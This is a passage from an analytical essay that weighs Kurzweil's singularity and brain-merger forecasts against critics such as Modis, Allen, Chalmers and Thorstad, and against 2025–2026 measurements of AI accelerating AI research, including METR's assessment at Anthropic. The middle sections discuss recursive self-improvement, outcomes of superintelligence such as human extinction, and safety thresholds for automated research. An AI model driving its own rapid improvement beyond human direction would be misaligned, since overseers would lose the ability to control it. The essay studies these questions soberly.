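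He thought that uploading a particular person might require a computer to reproduce individual neurons in detail. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each, 200 signals per second and 1,000 calculations per signal, which gives about 10¹⁹ calculations per second. If that is the right standard for a brain, the ratio in the 2040s falls from a billion to a million.

The price forecast is the weakest input. In the book, Kurzweil predicts that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. That billionfold improvement requires thirty doublings in about fourteen years, or one every five or six months. Yet he puts the rate in 2005 at one doubling a year, and at that rate thirty doublings would take until the 2060s. He also gives a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰, which counts specialised chips and idle computers borrowed over the internet.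 From that figure, computing power per dollar would still have to double about every eight months.

Even the curve in Kurzweil's own 2001 essay falls short of his 2005 figure of 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2045. It gives about 2 × 10²⁴ for that year, roughly forty times too few, and does not reach 10²⁶ until about 2049. A four-year delay would hardly matter to most readers, but the discrepancy shows that he chose the growth rate rather than deriving it from the data.

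Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. Personal computers have fallen short of the book's trend line, which put them at 10¹⁶ by 2025. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, which went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs about 10¹⁴ ordinary 32-bit calculations per second, so $1,000 bought roughly 200 times less computing power than he forecast. The card is much faster at the less precise 4-bit arithmetic that many AI models can use. By that measure, at Nvidia's advertised peak speed, the shortfall is only about sixfold. Spending has grown so fast during the boom in AI data centres that his figure of a trillion dollars a year by 2030 now looks cautious.

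AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument by a research group that studies AI forecasts, notes that Kurzweil compares the computing power built in one year with that of all existing brains, when he should count all the computers in use. This makes little practical difference, because if production doubles every year, all earlier computers together add only about as much power as the latest year's.

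AI Impacts' stronger objection is that Kurzweil does not explain why the Singularity should require a billionfold ratio. By his figures, new machines will match all human brains in the early 2030s, but he says this is not yet a "profound expansion" of intelligence. On the growth he assumes between then and the mid-2040s, the ratio would pass a thousand around 2036 and a million around 2040. Either threshold would be as defensible as a billion, and choosing a thousand would move the Singularity nearly ten years earlier without any change in the technology.

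### Why computing power does not make a mind or an interface

Kurzweil agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence. In the 2005 book he expected $1,000 to buy the hardware for one brain by about 2020, and thought the software would take about a decade longer. His date of 2029 for human-level AI depends on the software forecast.

The book illustrates this with a one-kilogram rock, whose atoms are constantly moving and changing state. Kurzweil estimates that this activity amounts to about 10⁴² calculations per second, ten trillion times more than all human brains together, even on his highest estimate for a brain. The rock does no useful computation because its activity has no useful organisation.

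Kurzweil thought the most promising way to find the right organisation was to copy it from the brain. Scanners would capture finer detail, researchers would turn the scans into working models of each region, and engineers would run the models on faster hardware. AI Impacts notes that he gives reasons to think this will happen quickly but never compares how many years it will take with how many the hardware will take. His argument therefore doesn't show that the software will be ready on time.

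No term in the sum represents a connection to a human brain, although Kurzweil implies one when he calls the new computers the "nonbiological portion of our intelligence". A data centre adds to the world's computing power as soon as someone switches it on, but it adds to a person's mind only if a device can carry signals between the two safely and fast enough for them to think together. Cheaper chips help engineers process signals from the brain, but they do not put electrodes next to neurons or prevent scarring.

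### S-curves and milestones

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that exponential growth never lasts. He says that natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling. Its formula is X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to an exponential.

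Modis thinks most people would notice the difference between an S-curve and the exponential it initially follows once the exponential is 15% higher. This happens when the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, leaving room to grow to only about seven times the current level. He also looked at when growth first seriously affected society in three cases: American oil production, the number of transistors on a chip, and world population. In each, growth had reached between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, which left at most a fourteenfold increase, whereas Kurzweil's forecast requires computing to grow many billions of times over.

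Kurzweil replies that each technology follows an S-curve, but a new one takes over when the old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. He predicted in 2001 that flat chips would stop shrinking by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would continue the trend. He accepts that physics eventually sets a limit, but thinks it lies far beyond what the Singularity requires. Modis answers that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

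Both may be right, since the argument is about where the ceiling lies, which is very hard to tell from the early part of a curve. Modis's own forecasts illustrate the difficulty. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, and then to pause for about a decade. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's people were online. His fitted curve for American oil implied a long decline, but fracking opened new fields, and in 2018 annual output passed its 1970 peak. These failures weaken Modis's claim that a fitted S-curve can rule out the Singularity, though they don't show that Kurzweil's exponential is correct.

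Modis has a special reason to object to another part of the argument, because Kurzweil used his data. A central graph in the 2005 book shows major events in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, arriving at ever shorter intervals. Modis had collected 302 such events from various authors' timelines and grouped them into 28 milestones. He admits the data are weak. One author gave him a list without dates, so he added the dates himself. Another list consisted of his own guesses, and a third came from a class assignment posted by a biology professor.

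He also suggests that the acceleration may be an illusion, since people remember recent events better than remote ones. An acquaintance told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years.

The exponential curve that Modis fitted to the milestones predicted new ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018. By 2022 they would be arriving every six days, and change would become infinite less than a year later. An S-curve fitted to the same data put the next milestone at 2033 and the one after that at 2078. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none of the milestones predicted by the exponential appeared. But there is no agreed test for a milestone, so someone else could argue that the rise of deep learning in the 2010s was one. Modis thinks that AI might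 form part of the milestone he expects around 2033.

Kurzweil does not base his date on this graph. When the writer Kevin Kelly discussed an attempt to extend it, Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension "utterly invalid". He said the graph shows only that change has accelerated. In his view, forecasters may extend a trend only if it plots exponential growth against ordinary calendar time and they have checked that some technology can sustain it. The attack on the milestones therefore does not affect the 2045 date, which gets no support from the cosmic history.

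### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the forecast for software. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review in 2011, they argued that science has a "complexity brake": as researchers learn more about a complicated natural system, they find more to explain. Kurzweil's growth model leaves out this possibility. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their view that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

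AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* describes three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would succeed by 2045. Detailed understanding would require a massive acceleration in neuroscience, which had barely begun to explain how the brain produces thought.

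They also did not think researchers could avoid the problem by copying a brain they did not understand. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with a bird. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because a programmer would also need to know how the parts work together. Similarly, researchers with a map of every neuron would still not know which features of the neurons they had to reproduce.

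Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen did not seem to have read the 2005 book, since he cited only the 2001 essay. The book contains an answer to the complexity brake. The human genome holds about six billion bits, much of it repetitive, and Kurzweil calculates that it can be compressed to between 30 and 100 million bytes. Even the upper figure is about a billion bits, a billionth of the 10¹⁸ bits he estimates for the detail in a mature brain. The brain's design must therefore be far simpler than the finished brain. The cerebellum, for instance, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times.

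This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every circuit in the brain needs a separate explanation. But although a small genome limits how much information evolution had to supply, it doesn't limit how long neuroscientists will need to understand the brain, because a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand. The same book discusses Rule 110, which sets each cell in a row to black or white based on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits in one sentence, yet with the right starting pattern it can carry out any computation, and in general the only way to learn what it will do is to run it. The genome also works only inside living cells, and the brain it builds then learns from years of experience.

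The neuroscientist David Linden made a related objection, that Kurzweil confuses collecting data about the brain with understanding it. Linden accepted that the data might be growing exponentially, but thought that understanding was growing only steadily, as it had in genetics after DNA sequencing became cheap.

AI developers have since avoided the brake by taking the route that Allen and Greaves thought would fail. They trained large neural networks on vast amounts of text and got systems that can converse, program and prove theorems, without first working out how people do these things. Kurzweil had suggested training neural networks and having them read the world's literature in 2001, though he thought copying the brain was the more compelling plan.

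The brake still matters for merging. A company can build AI without understanding the brain, but an engineer who wants to add artificial neurons to someone's cortex must know what signals the existing neurons exchange and what those signals mean. The strongest reason to think AI could overcome this too is its success with protein folding, another problem in the 2005 book. Biologists could not yet predict the three-dimensional shape a protein folds into, and Kurzweil expected supercomputers to do it by simulating the forces between atoms. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem for single proteins by learning from examples, without a complete theory of folding. But AlphaFold learned from a public archive of well over 100,000 measured structures, and scientists could check its predictions against experiments. No comparable archive records what happens when a device exchanges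 detailed signals with a healthy human cortex, and collecting one would require implants in many people.

### Scoring the predictions

Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to trust his later dates. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The top two grades total 127, which gives the 86% success rate that his supporters often quote.

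Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first picked ten of the book's predictions for 2009 at random and graded them himself. He found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. He wanted judges with no stake in the result, so for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) he divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to grade them. They used a five-point scale from true to false, with a middle grade for cases they could not decide, and roughly half of their grades were favourable. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, which did considerably worse. More than half of the grades were outright "false".

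Much of the gap between the two scores for 2009 depends on how a judge treats vague or compound statements. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, another early forecast, Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 computers would "disappear", glasses and contact lenses would project displays directly onto the retina, and everyone would have very fast wireless internet at all times. By the end of 2009 many people carried phones with mobile internet, and laboratories had built retinal displays, but hardly anyone wore one. A generous judge could call the forecast mostly right because the technology existed, but a strict judge would say that Kurzweil had described daily life and got it wrong.

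The science writer John Rennie argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2010 that many of Kurzweil's predictions were too vague to be proved wrong. Counting correct predictions also gives an obvious forecast, such as the spread of portable computers, the same weight as a surprising one. Neither Kurzweil nor Armstrong compared the results with another forecaster's, or with a simple rule such as expecting computers to get cheaper and smaller. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether a score of 50% is impressive or poor.

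Armstrong's grades are a better guide than Kurzweil's own, because several people other than Kurzweil judged each batch of forecasts. The grades for the ten-year forecasts suggest that he had a good sense of where computing was going but expected people to adopt it too soon. His accuracy fell sharply at twenty years, and the book predicted human-level AI thirty years ahead. Neither exercise could test that prediction or any about robots in the brain, and skill at forecasting computers does not necessarily carry over to surgery.

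### The dates as they stand in December 2026

Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 no longer looks rash, though it did for most of the period since 1999. He also expected computers to read and understand documents on their own in the second decade of the century, and language models began to do this convincingly at the end of that decade. He was right that much cheaper computing would be central to progress, but he overestimated how cheap it would become and expected brain scans to contribute far more than they have.

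Three years remain, and whether the prediction comes true will depend on which version one uses. In the 2005 book, a computer had to pass the Turing test, meaning that judges who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil bet that this would happen by 2029, and he now looks likely to be right about the computer's ability, whatever the judges of the bet decide. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a much stronger version, in which AI will "do everything that any human being can do". That would include nursing a patient and repairing a roof, so this version could easily fail in 2029 even if AI had by then surpassed people at most office work.

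Kurzweil's forecasts about the brain have fared much worse. In May 2006 he wrote that researchers would work out the operating principles of the brain's several hundred regions "within about twenty years". That period has ended, and neuroscientists are still far from such an account. In 2001 he described a plan to scan a mouse's nervous system at very fine resolution. In 2024, after years of work, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of a much smaller brain, that of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons.

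Kurzweil's original date for brain-scanning robots is still a little over three years away, but nobody has put a robot that can navigate the capillaries into a human brain. In 2001 he supported the forecast by noting that the working parts of many technologies were shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 in length every decade. A modern transistor is already much smaller than a red blood cell, so size is no longer the main obstacle. The robot would also need power, steering and a way to communicate through tissue, without blocking blood vessels or provoking the immune system. Linden doubted that the brain had enough room for such robots to move around.

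None of this disproves the new date in the late 2030s. Kurzweil is counting on human-level AI to speed up the work, so slow progress before 2029 is compatible with his forecast. But the date no longer has the kind of support he regards as his strength, which for computing was a century of measured prices. He has no series of working brain robots whose improvement he could extrapolate to the 2030s, and the forecast depends on what a future AI might achieve in about ten years, including time to test the robots in living people.

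## 2010–2026: The intelligence explosion argued and measured

Human-level AI would be more likely to produce Kurzweil's brain robots by the late 2030s if it also sped up its own development, as in the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described. Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument in 2010. Critics have since given reasons to expect AI research to slow down, and in 2026 evaluators measured how much AI was already speeding it up.

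### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers claims that someone will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person within centuries, that AI more intelligent than any person will follow within decades, and that superintelligence will follow within decades of that. This timetable is much slower than Kurzweil's. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

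Each claim holds only if there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. Examples include a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a ban on building such AI, and a lack of interest in building it. But if a machine tried to design a better one and wasn't clever enough, that would count against the argument itself.

He supports the first claim partly by pointing to the brain, which appears to be a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it. He also points to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Designers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it faster, unless evolution needed extraordinary luck or a history too complex to repeat.

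Whether AI can then go beyond the human level depends on how people build it. Chalmers looks for an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes intelligent beings but isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has the same problem, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning, the method behind today's leading systems, is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Merging with machines by uploading would therefore not by itself make anyone superintelligent, because someone would still have to find a way to improve the uploaded mind.

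The last claim, that superintelligence will follow, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build an AI 10% more intelligent than themselves, it builds one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, the latest machine is over 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers.

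Chalmers offers little evidence for proportionality beyond the example of Alan Turing. He considers Turing's advantage over ordinary people in design ability relatively small, yet Turing helped to create the computer. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this example comes from the very start of a field, when easy discoveries were still available, and that Turing's advantage may not have been small.

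Another version of Chalmers's argument avoids the disputed idea of general intelligence. It needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system create successors with more of it. Programming ability would then grow explosively, but other abilities would do the same only if enough programming skill also produced them, or produced machines that had them. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. If the link fails, machines become ever better at programming without becoming much better at the things people care about, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle.

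He thought that if an explosion did not happen, the most likely reason would be that people, or the machines themselves, chose not to continue. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told him that the US government would probably not prevent an explosion, because another country might then produce one first.

### Four outcomes for humans

The argument does not settle what happens to people once superintelligence exists. Chalmers gives four options, one of which is extinction. Under isolation, humans and superhuman AI have little or no contact, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. He compares this to a society that cuts itself off from progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, people share a world with machines that think enormously faster than they do. He suspects that this would be unworkable, and that it would make human lives less significant even if the machines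 valued human happiness above everything else.

Chalmers prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He expects enhancement that keeps a biological core to be at best a first stage, because neurons are slow and the brain's structure may limit what implants can add. To keep up with the machines in the long run, people would probably have to give up the biological brain entirely. On this view, Kurzweil's capillary robots would be a temporary measure, and anyone who wanted to remain the machines' equal would eventually face the question of whether an upload is the same person.

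Chalmers also argues that an enhanced or simulated human would probably keep roughly human values, whose flaws are at least familiar. He therefore recommends building human-based AI before other kinds, if possible. AI companies have built other kinds first, so integration, if it comes, will probably be a product of advanced AI.

### Why progress might slow down

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow ever faster until it far exceeded ours. He calls such sustained acceleration an extraordinary claim and asks for correspondingly strong evidence, because rapid growth often stops. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past population growth, and the curve reached infinity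 on Friday 13 November 2026. But the growth rate began to fall decades before that date.

One reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they got fewer than one.

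The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the same effect for computer chips in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. But Thorstad reports from their work that research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, so chipmakers kept up the pace only by putting about eighteen times as much effort into research. The economists found that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves roughly every 13 years.

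Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. If an AI system speeds up nine-tenths of a job without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations takes time, and Thorstad thinks it unlikely that every such process could become thousands of times more efficient at once. Physics also limits chips, because the transistors in the best ones are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and pushing more energy through a circuit can overheat it.

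Thorstad also argues that adding computing power increases intelligence less than people suppose. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

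Chess and Go are weaker evidence than they look, because their ratings use a logarithmic scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points, and a player rated 800 above should score about a hundred times as many. So a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had warned that his own argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) goes further and argues that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Without such a measure, neither side can prove that "intelligence" is growing linearly or exponentially, although both can count how much research a given result takes.

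### A model of the feedback

Bloom and his co-authors showed that steady progress requires ever more research. In an intelligence explosion, AI would supply that extra research. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a rough note from the research group Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three ways this could happen. AI could improve its own software, chip technology, or chip production. The software feedback could start soonest because it needs no new factories.

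Forethought's model depends on r, the number of times capability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. "Capability" means roughly how much a company can get out of a fixed stock of chips. If better software halves the computing an AI researcher needs, the company can run twice as many AI researchers without making each one twice as clever.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort rises in proportion to capability. Doubling capability needs total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one. The AI is also twice as capable as it was during the previous doubling, so it does that research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

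The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings raise capability about a thousandfold.

| Value of r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |
| 2, but three months of every doubling never shrink | 12, 9.4, 7.5, 6.2 | 5 years |

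When r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so in the model infinitely many doublings take only 41 months. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is 0.5, AI still does all the research and keeps improving, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress soon becomes imperceptible.

The last row adds a fixed bottleneck, such as a training run or an equipment delivery that always takes three months. The doubling time then shrinks towards three months but never goes below it, so capability no longer becomes infinite. Thorstad is right that a single bottleneck can stop growth from accelerating for ever, but that may not be very reassuring, because capability still grows a thousandfold in five years.

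Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. When effort grows steadily, its running total grows at about the same rate, so the model gives an r of about 5 for chips. An r far above 1 is therefore compatible with the eighteenfold fall in research productivity. If better chips had automatically produced proportionally more chip research, progress would have accelerated, at least until it reached physical limits. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors' estimates imply an r of only about a third.

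AI software has a much shorter record. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the evidence so far suggests feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means an r above 1. They respond to the bottleneck objection by pointing out that better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient, so the three months in the table might shrink too.

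Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), added further details, including limits on software efficiency and diminishing returns from adding AI researchers in parallel. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Both papers rely heavily on one set of estimates, published by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, so their agreement about r is not independent confirmation. The best estimate is also close to 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown, so a small error could reverse the prediction.

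### How long a task AI can complete

Thorstad challenged believers in the singularity to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth. The best candidate so far comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and calls this length the agent's time horizon.

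A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not the time an agent works unsupervised, since agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and seventeen minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

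*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November, and adds tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In the update, METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

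Growth in the horizon may have sped up. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that from 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, which is slower than a doubling every four months. The feedback model predicts a shrinking doubling time when r is above 1. But AI companies were also spending much more on computing over the same period, and extra spending can shorten doubling times without any feedback.

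The exact horizons are uncertain. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her guess was much too low, because METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the old test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

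The trend in time horizons looks more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis also could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time as well.

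A larger doubt arises because METR's main tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In the November update, METR also tried tasks that require judgement, as Newsroom America reports. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model to program by rewarding it whenever the code works, but they have no such quick signal for whether a research direction is worth a year of effort.

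### Acceleration inside Anthropic

Time horizons measure what AI can do, but an intelligence explosion also requires AI to help build better AI faster. METR studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

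METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends heavily on how one analyses the index. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and only 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

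METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that bears most directly on Thorstad's objection.

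Cotra (2026), who didn't take part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress takes about ten times as much research labour. Progress comes from more computing as well as better software, so software must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so this speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten to allow for the easy ideas that researchers have already used up. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelve times.

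Both sides can use this calculation. Ten times the labour produced only about twice the progress, which is the kind of drag Thorstad describes. But progress did double, and Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Thorstad replied to Chalmers that a high growth rate at one point on a curve is poor evidence that it will last, and the same objection applies to Cotra's extrapolation. METR's data cover about one year at one company, but superintelligence would require the feedback to continue through many rounds of improvement.

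Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation of research is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

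In early November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that the company had probably already crossed it. The rule counts both expected and observed progress, so Anthropic could meet it partly because of a forecast. The filing shows that the company takes the prospect of rapid self-improvement seriously enough to warn investors, but it adds little to METR's evidence that such improvement has begun.

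The models' poor judgement in METR's November tests is compatible with faster progress at Anthropic, because a company can move much faster if AI writes the code, runs the experiments and analyses the data while people decide what to try. That division of labour may not last. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. As long as people choose the direction, however, their judgement limits the speed of the whole process, like the fixed three months in the table, even if the other parts speed up enormously.

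Evidence from 2026 makes the first step of the merger claim, AI that far exceeds human ability, considerably more likely than it looked when Thorstad wrote. AI has begun to accelerate AI research, at least on well-specified work, and the measured trend is steep. The evidence doesn't show that AI can take over choosing research directions, or that r will stay above 1 long enough to produce superintelligence.

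### From AI research to brain devices

None of these measurements tests the second step, that superhuman AI would soon produce technology for joining brains to machines. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks that a computer can score, and its study of Anthropic tracks how quickly one company's models improve. An AI could complete all of METR's tasks without designing anything that works inside living tissue.

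In Chalmers's terms, the second step works only if skill at AI research brings with it the ability to build brain devices. It may do so indirectly, since an AI that is very good at designing other AIs might design one that is very good at neuroscience. But even a good designer needs experiments, and Cotra's calculation suggests how much they matter. When labour and experiments count equally, ten times the labour makes discoveries about 3.2 times faster. If labour counted for only a fifth in implant research and experiments for the rest, ten times the labour would speed up discovery by less than 60%. Nobody has measured the right proportion for implants, but surgeons cannot repeat a failed experiment the same afternoon, as software researchers can.

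AI could help by running many experiments at once or by replacing some of them with simulations. Running experiments in parallel saves time, but it does not make scar tissue form faster. If a regulator wants to know whether an implant still works safely after five years, patients must be followed for five years, however many are enrolled. Simulations could shorten the wait only if they predicted what happens in real brains, and researchers would have to check those predictions against patients who had already lived with implants for years.

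## 2016–2026: Brain implants and keeping pace with AI

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, argues that AI will leave people behind unless they connect their brains to computers. At a technology conference in 2016, he said that even in a mild scenario AI would treat people like house cats. He proposed a "high-bandwidth neural interface with your digital self", according to the South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk calls for brain computers to avoid becoming pets to AI*. He founded the implant company Neuralink the same year.

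Musk explained his reasoning in August 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. A speaker has to compress an idea into a few syllables and hope the listener can reconstruct it. Musk estimates that people communicate less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day. (A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) He said an AI that can communicate at terabits per second would get bored waiting for a person to finish, and that it would be "like talking to a tree". He therefore wants a faster way to communicate, and guessed that Neuralink might reach a megabit per second within five years.

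In *The Merge* (2017), Altman gave a different reason for joining with AI. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so he thought it best for people and machines to form one team. He believed the merge had already begun, because phones and social media feeds were steering what people did and felt. He wrote that it could continue through electrodes, or through people becoming close friends with a chatbot.

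Altman's argument doesn't depend on the speed of communication, but it has a different gap, because connecting a brain to an AI does not give the two the same goals. If their goals conflict, the conflict remains, but the AI is now connected to the user's brain. If developers can build an AI whose goals include people's well-being, people can be on the same team as the AI without surgery.

### Bostrom's objections

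The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued against brain implants as a route to superhuman intelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Implanted electrodes can shift or cause bleeding or infection. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention and verbal memory. People with a severe disability may accept such risks, but Bostrom doubted that healthy people would benefit enough to justify them, since they can already use a computer with their eyes and hands.

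He also doubted that a faster input would make anyone more intelligent. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, which the visual cortex is highly adapted to interpret. Extra data would do little to speed up thought unless engineers also upgraded the tissue that interprets it. Since that tissue includes almost the whole brain, they would in effect be building an artificial brain. They would then have human-level AI, which could run just as well outside the body.

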